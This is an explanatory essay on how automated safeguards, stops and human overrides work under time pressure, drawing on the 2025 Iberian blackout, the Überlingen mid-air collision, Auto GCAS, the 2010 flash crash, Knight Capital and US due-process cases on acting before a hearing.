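Red Eléctrica's operators noticed they had less room to control the voltage. They asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start up, which would take an hour and a half. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), they expected it to be running by 14:00.

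### The last 90 seconds

The voltage began its final rise at 12:32:00. The table combines ENTSO-E's timings with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's full report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Many small ones also reduce output or disconnect. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW. |
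| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. The link to Morocco has already gone. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, stops. The grid collapses. |

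The first row matters because a Spanish rule required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage was. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) gives an example in which a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power for each megawatt it generates. At that ratio, reducing output by 500 MW removes about 100 Mvar of absorption. The plants had reduced output partly to follow their schedules, and the loss of absorption raised the voltage as a side effect.

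The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, so losing it had a larger effect than the whole 500 MW reduction. The local voltage rose from about 418 kV to 424 kV. Nineteen seconds later the Badajoz plants disconnected, which raised the voltage again and set off the next group of disconnections within about a second.

Renewable plants and fast electronics did not have to behave this way. Portugal required renewable plants to help control voltage automatically, and Bialek notes that the country had no voltage problem of its own before Spain's collapse brought down its grid.

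### Reactors that people switched by hand

Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had been reconnecting reactors since 12:22, but they had to choose and switch each one by hand. The panel concluded that operators could not have connected the rest in time.

It also found, as Albustami and Taha report, that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts continuously by itself could have limited the voltage in that time, and Spain was also short of such equipment. The wind and solar plants could not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to, with no financial penalty.

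Other countries automate their reactors. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, says that France automates about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. EPRI warns that engineers have to size and place the devices carefully, because automatic switching can otherwise push the voltage too high or too low itself.

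The 19 seconds between the events in Granada and Badajoz were too short for an operator to diagnose the problem and choose a reactor, but they might have been long enough for an automatic switch. The panel's simulations show that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends automating the reactors.

EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Control rooms commonly have software that checks the grid every few minutes, and if a rapid series of changes happens between checks, operators may act on outdated results. EPRI could not tell from the published investigations which tools Red Eléctrica's operators had or what warnings they received.

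The parties disagree about who was most at fault. Red Eléctrica emphasises that power plants failed to control voltage as required. EPRI, in a review paid for by two large Spanish power companies, emphasises the grid's long-standing voltage problems and its reliance on manual switching. Evidence supports both accounts, and the panel's list of causes includes both kinds of failure. In April 2026, according to Bialek, Spain's regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies.

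### Relays that protected plants and weakened the grid

When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the 400 kV grid was within Spain's limit of 435 kV. But the relay was measuring the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer, where the normal voltage is 220 kV.

A transformer can adjust the ratio between the voltages on its two sides, but it does so slowly to avoid reacting to every brief change. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. As the grid recovered, the voltage on the plant's side rose too high, and a relay acted on it while the operators were watching a different voltage.

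Red Eléctrica calls this disconnection incorrect because the plant was required to stay connected at that grid voltage. The plant's owner could reply that the relay had measured a real overvoltage and protected expensive equipment. Whether the trip was wrong depends on what the relay was supposed to protect. Disconnecting may have been right for the transformer, but it was disastrous for the grid, because each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and made the next disconnection more likely.

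The panel found that many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, which makes some trips harder to defend. Some relays had thresholds that were too low, and some acted with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica says one solar plant in Cáceres tripped at a voltage below the level it was required to withstand for an hour.

Following the rules would not have left much margin either. Most of Europe keeps 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, and others up to 440. The grid could therefore be at its permitted maximum when some plants had reached the limit of their obligation to stay connected. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives the last reading at one Badajoz connection as 434 kV.

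Rooftop solar panels added to the problem. Data from two manufacturers show that their equipment disconnected as the grid voltage rose. Grid operators could neither monitor these small systems individually nor control them.

### Load shedding in the wrong emergency

Losing so much generation also made the frequency fall. European grids run at 50 hertz, and automatic load shedding in Spain starts when the frequency drops to 49.5 hertz. It first disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps, then more pumps, and then other customers at 49 hertz. The panel found that the load shedding worked as designed.

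Disconnecting customers could not stop the collapse, because the grid's frequency was too low and its voltage too high, and these problems needed opposite remedies. Disconnecting customers raises the frequency, but it also raises the voltage, because the lines carry less current and the customers' machines stop absorbing reactive power. The higher voltage caused more power plants to disconnect, which lowered the frequency again.

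EPRI argues that load shedding can speed up a collapse of this kind. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean Spain would have been safer without load shedding. By the time it began, Spain had lost 2.5 gigawatts of generation and was falling out of step with France. Red Eléctrica thinks the system was already beyond saving by then.

An earlier decision made the shortage worse. While fighting the oscillations, operators had set the direct-current link to France to export a constant 1,000 MW from Spain. In that mode, the link did not respond to the falling frequency, so it kept exporting while Spain ran short of power. The setting had been useful at 12:10, but it was harmful by 12:33, when operators had only seconds to change it.

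UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* points out that the panel found even much more *inertia* would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which slows changes in frequency, and some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it. The panel recommends updating emergency plans so that they respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency.

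### What people have to settle beforehand

A threshold needs a level, a delay and a place to measure. In Spain, some relays had levels that were too low, some had no delay, and some measured a voltage that the operators could not see. A threshold also needs some distance from normal operation. The panel wants Spain to adopt the European limit of 420 kV, which would leave at least 15 kV between that limit and the voltage at which a plant that follows the rules could disconnect. PG&E's settings also involve a choice about weather, because a threshold that is right on a damp day may be wrong in a drought.

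Thresholds that are sensible for each device can still be dangerous together. PG&E's switches have to be fast enough to prevent a fire but slow enough for the one nearest the fault to open first. In Spain, hundreds of owners had set relays to protect their own plants, and together those settings disconnected the plants one after another. Somebody has to check the devices as a group. Albustami and Taha propose software that takes each plausible next event, such as the loss of one plant, and calculates whether it would push any other relay past its limit before the voltage controls could respond. In a simulated grid that reproduced the Iberian cascade, the software identified the event that started the cascade. So far they have tested it only in simulations, and it needs the relays' settings. Where those are missing, it can still show which plants it cannot confirm are safe.

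People also have to write down which emergency the equipment is for. Load shedding was meant for a shortage of power, and it worked as intended in an emergency where cutting load did not help. PG&E's ordinary fast-trip settings can miss a fallen wire, so the company added a second system. Europe's rules for classifying grid incidents had the same limitation. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. Under the rules, high voltage is a violation only after 30 seconds, so this did not qualify.

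Small failures can reveal such gaps before a large one occurs. Between 11:04 and 11:09 on the day of the blackout, the voltage in parts of Spain rose by about 30 kV, and transformers supplying the railway disconnected at two substations. The grid voltage there was within limits, as it would later be at Granada. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to the blackout. The panel now recommends a routine check after every unexpected disconnection, even when nothing else goes wrong. On 28 April, there would have been about 80 minutes to find the problem through such a check, slightly less time than the gas plant in Andalusia needed to start.

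## How should an override or a pause work when seconds count?

Spain's operators were too slow to interfere with the relays. When people can act as fast as the equipment, a different danger is that the two give opposite instructions and nobody knows which to follow.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

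The aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. It first warns pilots that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken and displayed command such as "climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre.

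| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend. |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend. TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster. |
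| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice. |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The discussion ended when the controller gave his second order. He then told the crew the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left.

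The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. He did not know that maintenance had turned off a visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone. When the Zurich controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft.

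The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS commands would probably have prevented it too if both crews had followed them, but one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller, so the aircraft collided.

TCAS could reverse its commands if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft were descending almost together, so TCAS never reversed its commands.

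### Who should prevail?

Guidance on this conflict already existed, but it was inconsistent. In 1997, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, had circulated training objectives under which pilots who received conflicting instructions should follow TCAS, as a letter from ICAO (2002) later pointed out. But ICAO's operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement". The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots that they must follow its commands. The Tupolev's manual treated controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, so the crew could not comply with both parts once the controller's instructions conflicted with TCAS. They had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because their airline's simulators did not have it.

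A similar conflict had occurred over Japan on 31 January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and a crew manoeuvred against the TCAS command. People on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives the date of the investigators' report on that incident as 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

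ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003) then settled the question by requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may refuse only if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or the ground take precedence. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the rule, forbids controllers from trying to change the aircraft's path from when the pilot reports an advisory until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. During that time, the controller is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre.

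There are good reasons for pilots to follow TCAS over the controller or their own judgment. A controller does not know that TCAS has issued a command unless the pilot reports it, and a pilot at night cannot reliably judge another aircraft's height by eye. The BFU argued that pilots have no better basis for their decision than TCAS. A pilot who overrides TCAS also ruins a plan the other crew is relying on.

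However, ICAO's 2003 text also keeps the pilot's "full authority" to choose the best course of action. The BFU had criticised almost the same wording in the old procedures because it thought the freedom this gave pilots was incompatible with how TCAS works.

### Do pilots follow the rule?

Pilots often do not accurately follow advisories from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. For some types of advisory, pilots responded correctly only about a third of the time by the stricter of the study's two measures. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports figures from an earlier edition of the study, in which pilots flew 58.7 percent of all advisories correctly, but only 33.7 percent of commands to climb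 or descend. In another 44.2 percent of the climb and descend cases, they changed course but did not reach the required vertical speed.

The stricter measure understates how well pilots follow commands. ICAO allows five seconds for a pilot to react to a first command. An aircraft in level flight then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute at the recommended acceleration, so a pilot who responds correctly can narrowly fail a check at eight seconds. The radar also updated only every four seconds. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots frequently flew climb and descend commands incorrectly even when the commands lasted longer, so timing can't explain all the failures.

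Airbus now offers an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre, so the pilot watches and takes over if necessary instead of carrying out the command. In data from more than 130,000 flights by two of Airbus's larger models, crews left the autopilot on for 91 percent of advisories. This suggests crews trusted it, but does not show how much safer it made them.

Airbus has also tried to prevent unnecessary commands. TCAS has no information on whether a climbing aircraft is about to level off, so it may predict a collision with another aircraft flying safely above. In the European study, 65 percent of commands were to level off. Another Airbus function slows the climb earlier, when TCAS gives its first warning, which often makes a command unnecessary.

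### A system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up, then returns control to the pilot. It needs no action from the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious, but the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes.

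Its designers ranked their priorities as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot, and preventing collisions, in that order. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably turn off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers made the system wait until almost the last moment, accepting that it might fail to prevent a few crashes so that it would very rarely activate needlessly.

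The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020.

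The organisations that developed the system supplied most of these figures, and some of the pilots might have recovered without help. There is little doubt about other cases. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart, and in one case the system took over at about 2,600 feet. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 deaths. Because the 98 percent figure is an estimate, the number of saves is better evidence of how the system has performed.

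Auto GCAS lets the pilot override it, while the TCAS rule mostly requires pilots to follow the system's instructions. One reason for the difference is that a fighter pilot who cancels a pull-up may have information the system lacks, such as that the low pass is deliberate. Another is that the ground doesn't move, whereas in a TCAS encounter the crew of the other aircraft may be relying on the pilot to follow the instruction. Boeing's redesign of the 737 MAX also left pilots able to overpower the software.

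An override is most useful when the person has information the machine lacks and can use it without disrupting anyone else's response. If neither is true, an override may just add another way to fail.

### The five-second pause

Auto GCAS uses the last available seconds, but a stock exchange can create extra ones by stopping trading.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. A fund manager was using a program to sell E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as worried traders bought and sold faster. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In the last four and a half minutes of the fall, the contract's price dropped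 more than 5 percent.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange operator CME automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Its "stop logic" checks for a chain reaction among investors' standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, in which each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gave new buyers time to come forward before the exchange matched the waiting sell orders.

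The pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. Prices then stabilised and began to rise. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing orders, which led to the recovery. The exchange has an interest in this explanation, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. But the timing supports it, and prices rose even though the fund manager's program, which had contributed to the fall, kept selling until 2:51.

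During the five-second pause, traders who were already watching, and their programs, only had to decide whether to buy at that price. They didn't have to work out why the market was falling, which would take a person far longer than five seconds. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might not be enough after major news. That makes sense, because people need longer to understand news than to notice a bargain.

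The recovery was also incomplete. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were still waiting than before.

### Cancelled trades and price bands

The pause did not cover individual shares, where a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45. In a joint report that September, staff of the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that many firms' trading programs had paused automatically when prices moved unusually fast. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at, and shares in large companies sold for a penny.

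That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. This undid more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. This after-the-fact review could reverse the harm because money and shares can be returned to their owners.

It was still a crude remedy. Someone who had sold at 59 percent below the earlier price got nothing back. A trader who had bought shares at a very low price and resold them might lose the first trade but still have to honour the second. If traders don't know which purchases will stand, they have a reason to stay away in the next crash, when the market needs buyers. CME Group recommended setting uniform standards in advance for cancelling trades, and ending stub quotes.

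Since 2013, US exchanges have tried to prevent extreme trades instead of cancelling them. Each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent in either direction during most of the day. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the best available price stays at one of these limits for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes.

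A mistaken order may disappear within the 15 seconds, in which case trading doesn't pause. If it doesn't disappear, trading pauses for five minutes, which gives traders time to look for news or a fault. The band works immediately, even if no one understands the cause.

### Knight Capital

Price bands limit how far a share's price can move, but a firm can still make millions of bad trades within them. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes.

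According to an SEC order issued the following year, Knight had installed new code on its order-sending system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained an old function that kept sending orders even after it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. When the market opened, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. The firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the system kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

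Knight's staff were trying to find the faulty code, which they had to do to repair the system but not to keep the losses from growing. To stop the losses, they only had to know that the firm was sending a huge number of orders it didn't want, and have a way to block all of them.

Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute, although some of the money was lost in getting rid of the shares afterwards. Suppose that finding the cause of a suspected fault takes five minutes and that blocking all orders unnecessarily for that time would cost $1 million in lost business. If p is the chance that the fault is real, stopping first is better when:

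p × $50 million > (1 − p) × $1 million

Stopping is the better choice whenever p, the probability of such a fault, is above about 2 percent. The figure for the cost of an unnecessary stop is invented, but even if it were ten times higher, a firm that saw a one-in-five chance of the fault should still stop rather than wait to be sure, because losses grow so fast.

### What makes a stop usable?

Stopping an automated system should take one clear action that works before anyone has found the cause of the problem. Knight's staff had to choose among possible repairs, and a reasonable guess made things worse. A single control that blocked every outgoing order would have spared them that choice. TCAS gives pilots a similarly simple command, although they still have to fly it accurately.

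People also need to know beforehand who may use the stop and whose order takes priority. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and at San Bruno nobody was clearly in charge of closing the valves. The rule adopted after Überlingen is better because it requires the pilot to act and the controller not to interfere. It also requires pilots to follow the controller's instructions again once they are clear of the conflict. A company that gives someone the power to stop a system should likewise decide who can restart it, and on what evidence.

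The stop has to lead to a known safe state. If Knight had blocked its orders after five minutes, it would still have owned many shares it didn't want, but the number would have stopped growing and staff could have taken more time to deal with them. An AI agent stopped partway through a task can also leave problems to clean up, so its designers have to decide what state a stop should leave the task in.

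A stop is of little use if it fails along with the system it is meant to stop. CME's pause worked because the exchange controlled it, so it didn't depend on the fund manager's program working properly. In Zurich, the visual alert depended on a radar computer that was unavailable because of maintenance. The backup telephone system was also faulty, and staff found out only when they needed it. The BFU recommended that the controller's screen show when the alert is unavailable and that the audible alert continue until someone acknowledges it.

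Regular drills can find such faults and give people practice. Some drills should be run with part of the equipment out of service, because the Zurich controller's difficulties came from several failures at once. Drills should also measure whether people finish the response in time. Airbus notes that some training programmes recommend practising the TCAS procedure at least once every three years. Pilots often miss the required vertical speed, so airlines have good reason to test whether that is often enough.

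### When there is nowhere safe to stop

Some systems can't stop safely. An airliner can't pause in the air, and at Überlingen the two aircraft would probably have collided even if both had stayed level. A power grid can't stop for five minutes while engineers think. For these systems, designers have to prepare a safer action instead of a stop, such as the coordinated climb and descent that TCAS commands. They can also limit how much the automation may do before a person has had time to respond.

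A stop can also move the harm to someone else. An aircraft that leaves its assigned altitude to avoid one collision could get in the way of a third aircraft. This seems to be rare, since none of the 1,084 encounters Michalski and Drozdowski recorded involved more than one threatening aircraft. ICAO still requires pilots to deviate no more than necessary.

Markets are more exposed to this problem because traders can see a pause coming. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed them for the day after a 7 percent fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule, saying it had a "magnet effect", in which investors rushed to sell before the market closed. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage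 points would stop anyone who had waited from selling that day.

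## When may an official act first and hear objections afterwards?

When China closed its markets early, investors who wanted to sell shares had no chance to object beforehand. Officials sometimes act without first hearing from the people affected, even when those people have done nothing wrong, and US courts have spent more than a century working out when this is lawful.

The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts generally take this to mean that officials must first tell people what they plan to do and listen to their objections. The chance to object is called a *hearing*, which can be anything from a formal session with witnesses to a short conversation.

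In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards, which lawyers call *summary action*. For example, the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a school must normally hear students before suspending them, but may suspend a student first if the student is a danger to people or property. Notice and a hearing then "should follow as soon as practicable", as *Procedural Due Process* (1976) recounts.

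Summary action is authorised in advance and reviewed afterwards. Courts decide whether the emergency is real enough, and the later review good enough, to justify acting first. Agencies can also make emergency rules without public comment, but the cases below are about how officials treat particular people and companies.

### Poultry in cold storage

In October 1906, a Chicago warehouse company was storing 47 barrels of poultry for a wholesale dealer. City health officials decided the poultry was unfit to eat and demanded that the company hand it over to be destroyed. A city ordinance allowed them to destroy such food without a hearing. The company refused and asked a federal court to stop them.

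In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company. The majority reasoned that rotten food is so dangerous that lawmakers may let officials destroy it immediately. The owner could still sue the officials afterwards, and they would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit. LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing* notes that the officials' own finding did not affect this right to sue.

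The company's best argument was that the city had time to hold a hearing first. According to Quimbee's *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago*, the company believed that the poultry was safe and would keep for three months in cold storage. The Court answered that someone would have to guard the poultry in the meantime, which would cost money and might not work. It left lawmakers to decide whether unfit food was urgent enough to skip a prior hearing, so the city did not have to show that these 47 barrels were about to reach consumers.

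### The stove and the stamped form

Margarita Fuentes of Florida bought a gas stove and a stereo from Firestone in instalments. She still owed about $200 when she and the company disagreed about repairs to the stove. Firestone filled in a form asking for the goods back, a court clerk stamped it, and a deputy sheriff took both items the same day. Fuentes had not yet heard that Firestone was suing her, and no one had checked whether its claim was justified.

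In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Florida law that allowed this, along with a similar law in Pennsylvania. It looked back at the cases in which it had let officials seize property before a hearing, including the Chicago poultry case, and found that they had three things in common:

- The seizure directly served an important public interest.
- There was a special need to act very quickly.
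- A government official was responsible for deciding, under a narrowly written law, that this particular seizure was necessary.

The seizure of the stove met none of these conditions. Firestone was collecting a private debt, it did not have to show that Fuentes was about to hide or damage the goods, and the clerk stamped the papers without deciding anything. The same problem arises when people overseeing automated decisions click "approve" every time.

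The third condition is the hardest for an automated system to meet. When a PG&E switch cuts off a power line, no official decides that this particular cut is necessary. The closest equivalent is the person who set the threshold and decided that morning to turn on the fast settings. None of the five main cases involved a machine, so they do not settle whether that person's earlier decisions would be enough.

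The three dissenting justices in *Fuentes* argued that sellers have little reason to seize goods wrongly, and that requiring hearings would make credit more expensive. Two years later, in *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Louisiana to seize a buyer's goods before a hearing. That case involved no public emergency either, but a judge controlled the process throughout, and the buyer could demand a hearing immediately afterwards. Better checks can therefore make up for a weaker emergency, at least when the property is a household appliance that the seller can return.

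### When is a hearing worth holding first?

George Eldridge began receiving disability benefits in June 1968. In March 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health, and he answered that his condition had not improved. After looking at medical reports, the agency told him it thought he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, but the government stopped his payments before he could have a full hearing.

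In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was lawful. The case involved no emergency, but courts still use its method to decide what kind of hearing people should get, and when. They weigh three factors, which LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge* summarises:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
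- the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would require

The Court thought Eldridge had less to lose than someone on welfare, because disability benefits did not depend on being poor. It expected a hearing to add little, because most of these decisions rested on doctors' written reports. Holding a hearing before every cutoff would be expensive, and anyone who won later would receive the missing payments.

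This is close to the rule for waiting, which compares the errors a review would catch with the cost of delay. Suppose a city-owned gas company wants to cut off a household in January over an unpaid bill. Five percent of these cutoffs are based on billing errors, a phone call would catch 80 percent of those errors, and each wrongful cutoff does $1,000 of harm. On average, a call prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 of harm. If the call costs the company $10, including the gas used in the meantime, the company should call first.

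Suppose the company wants to cut off the same household because gas is building up in the basement. The household would lose the same heat, so the first factor is unchanged. But the resident probably can't prove over the phone that there is no leak, and a few minutes' delay could be fatal. The company should close the valve and talk to the resident afterwards.

The second factor is often hard to measure. In *Mathews*, the two sides disagreed about how often the government reversed its decisions. The rate was 3.3 percent overall, but 58.6 percent among decisions that people took all the way to a hearing. The low figure may miss errors that nobody appealed, and the high one comes from cases that people thought were worth fighting. To find its real error rate, an agency has to check a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody complained about.

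### Someone who can correct the mistake

Willie and Mary Craft bought a house in Memphis that had two sets of gas and electric meters. For about a year, the city's utility sent them two bills a month, and it cut off their service five times for nonpayment. Mary Craft tried to find out why there were two bills, but according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), she could not get a satisfactory explanation or any suggestion of where else to turn.

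The Court ruled that the utility had to tell customers, before cutting them off, that they could dispute the bill. It also had to let them speak to an employee with authority to correct a mistake. An informal meeting would be enough. The Court noted that losing heat or water even briefly can threaten people's health, and that a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to settle a billing dispute.

The three dissenting justices thought that customers already knew they could complain, and that someone facing a serious enough loss could go to a lawyer. The Crafts' experience is evidence against the first point, because Mary Craft complained but did not reach anyone who could solve the problem.

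The utility then rewrote its notices and procedures. *Termination Procedures and the Due Process Clause* (Graves, 1980) reproduces them as a model for other city utilities.

A billing dispute can wait, so the utility could be required to hear the customer before cutting off service. After an emergency cutoff, the customer still needs the same kind of contact. If spilled solvent triggers a sensor that shuts off the gas, the tenant needs to reach someone who can send a crew and get it turned back on. If call centre staff can only read out "gas detected" from a screen, the tenant would be like Mary Craft, unable to reach anyone with the power to fix the problem.

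### Stopping a mine

Under a 1977 U.S. federal law on surface coal mining, an inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public, or significant and imminent harm to the environment, must immediately order the mine to stop the work responsible. The mine's operator does not get a hearing before the order.

Mining companies in Virginia challenged the law. Early in the dispute, a federal trial court agreed with them that inspectors could not stop a mine for 30 days without notice or a hearing, according to ELR's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. But the companies lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981).

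One reason was that the statute specified what inspectors should look for. It defined imminent danger partly by whether a rational person would accept exposure to the hazard for as long as it took to fix, which is a comparison between the time available and the time required.

Another reason was that the companies could get a quick review. An operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The order also expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine. After that, the operator could go to court.

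The companies argued that inspectors had issued some orders by mistake. The Court replied that some mistakes are inevitable under any system of regulation, and that the test was whether the procedure as a whole could treat people fairly. This was a reasonable answer to companies that wanted to strike down the whole law, though it would be less satisfying to an operator who had lost five days of production because an inspector misjudged a slope.

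### What officials owe in return

An official who acts first needs a standard that others can check later. In Chicago, a jury could decide whether poultry had been rotten, and in Texas anyone can compare ERCOT's reserve with its written threshold. If the law had only told officials to act when they felt it was necessary, a later hearing would have little to test.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. In the Chicago case, the health officials were responsible and might have to defend their decision before a jury. In *Fuentes*, nobody was, since Firestone only asked for the goods, the clerk only stamped the form and the deputy only followed the order. Automated systems can divide responsibility in the same way among the company that made the sensor, the engineer who chose its settings and the operator on duty.

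The later hearing has to happen soon enough to matter. In 1976, New York's racing authorities suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing. But state law set no deadline for the hearing and gave the authorities up to 30 days after it to decide. He could therefore have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it, and the Court held that this denied him due process.

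Finally, there has to be a remedy if the official was wrong. The 1908 decision relied on the owner's right to sue the officials, but courts have since weakened this remedy by developing *qualified immunity*. Officials now usually do not have to pay damages in federal civil rights cases unless they violated a clearly established right, so an owner who proves that the food was good could still recover nothing from the official who destroyed it.

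But officials who might have to pay personally may hesitate in a real emergency, which is why the investigators of the 2003 blackout wanted legal protection for operators. The government or company could pay the compensation instead. Operators could then act without fear of losing their homes, and a household that lost its heat by mistake would still be compensated.

### Harm that no later hearing can repair

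Justice Brewer dissented in the Chicago case without giving reasons, so the best objection is the company's own argument that the poultry was in a freezer and there was time to hear objections first.

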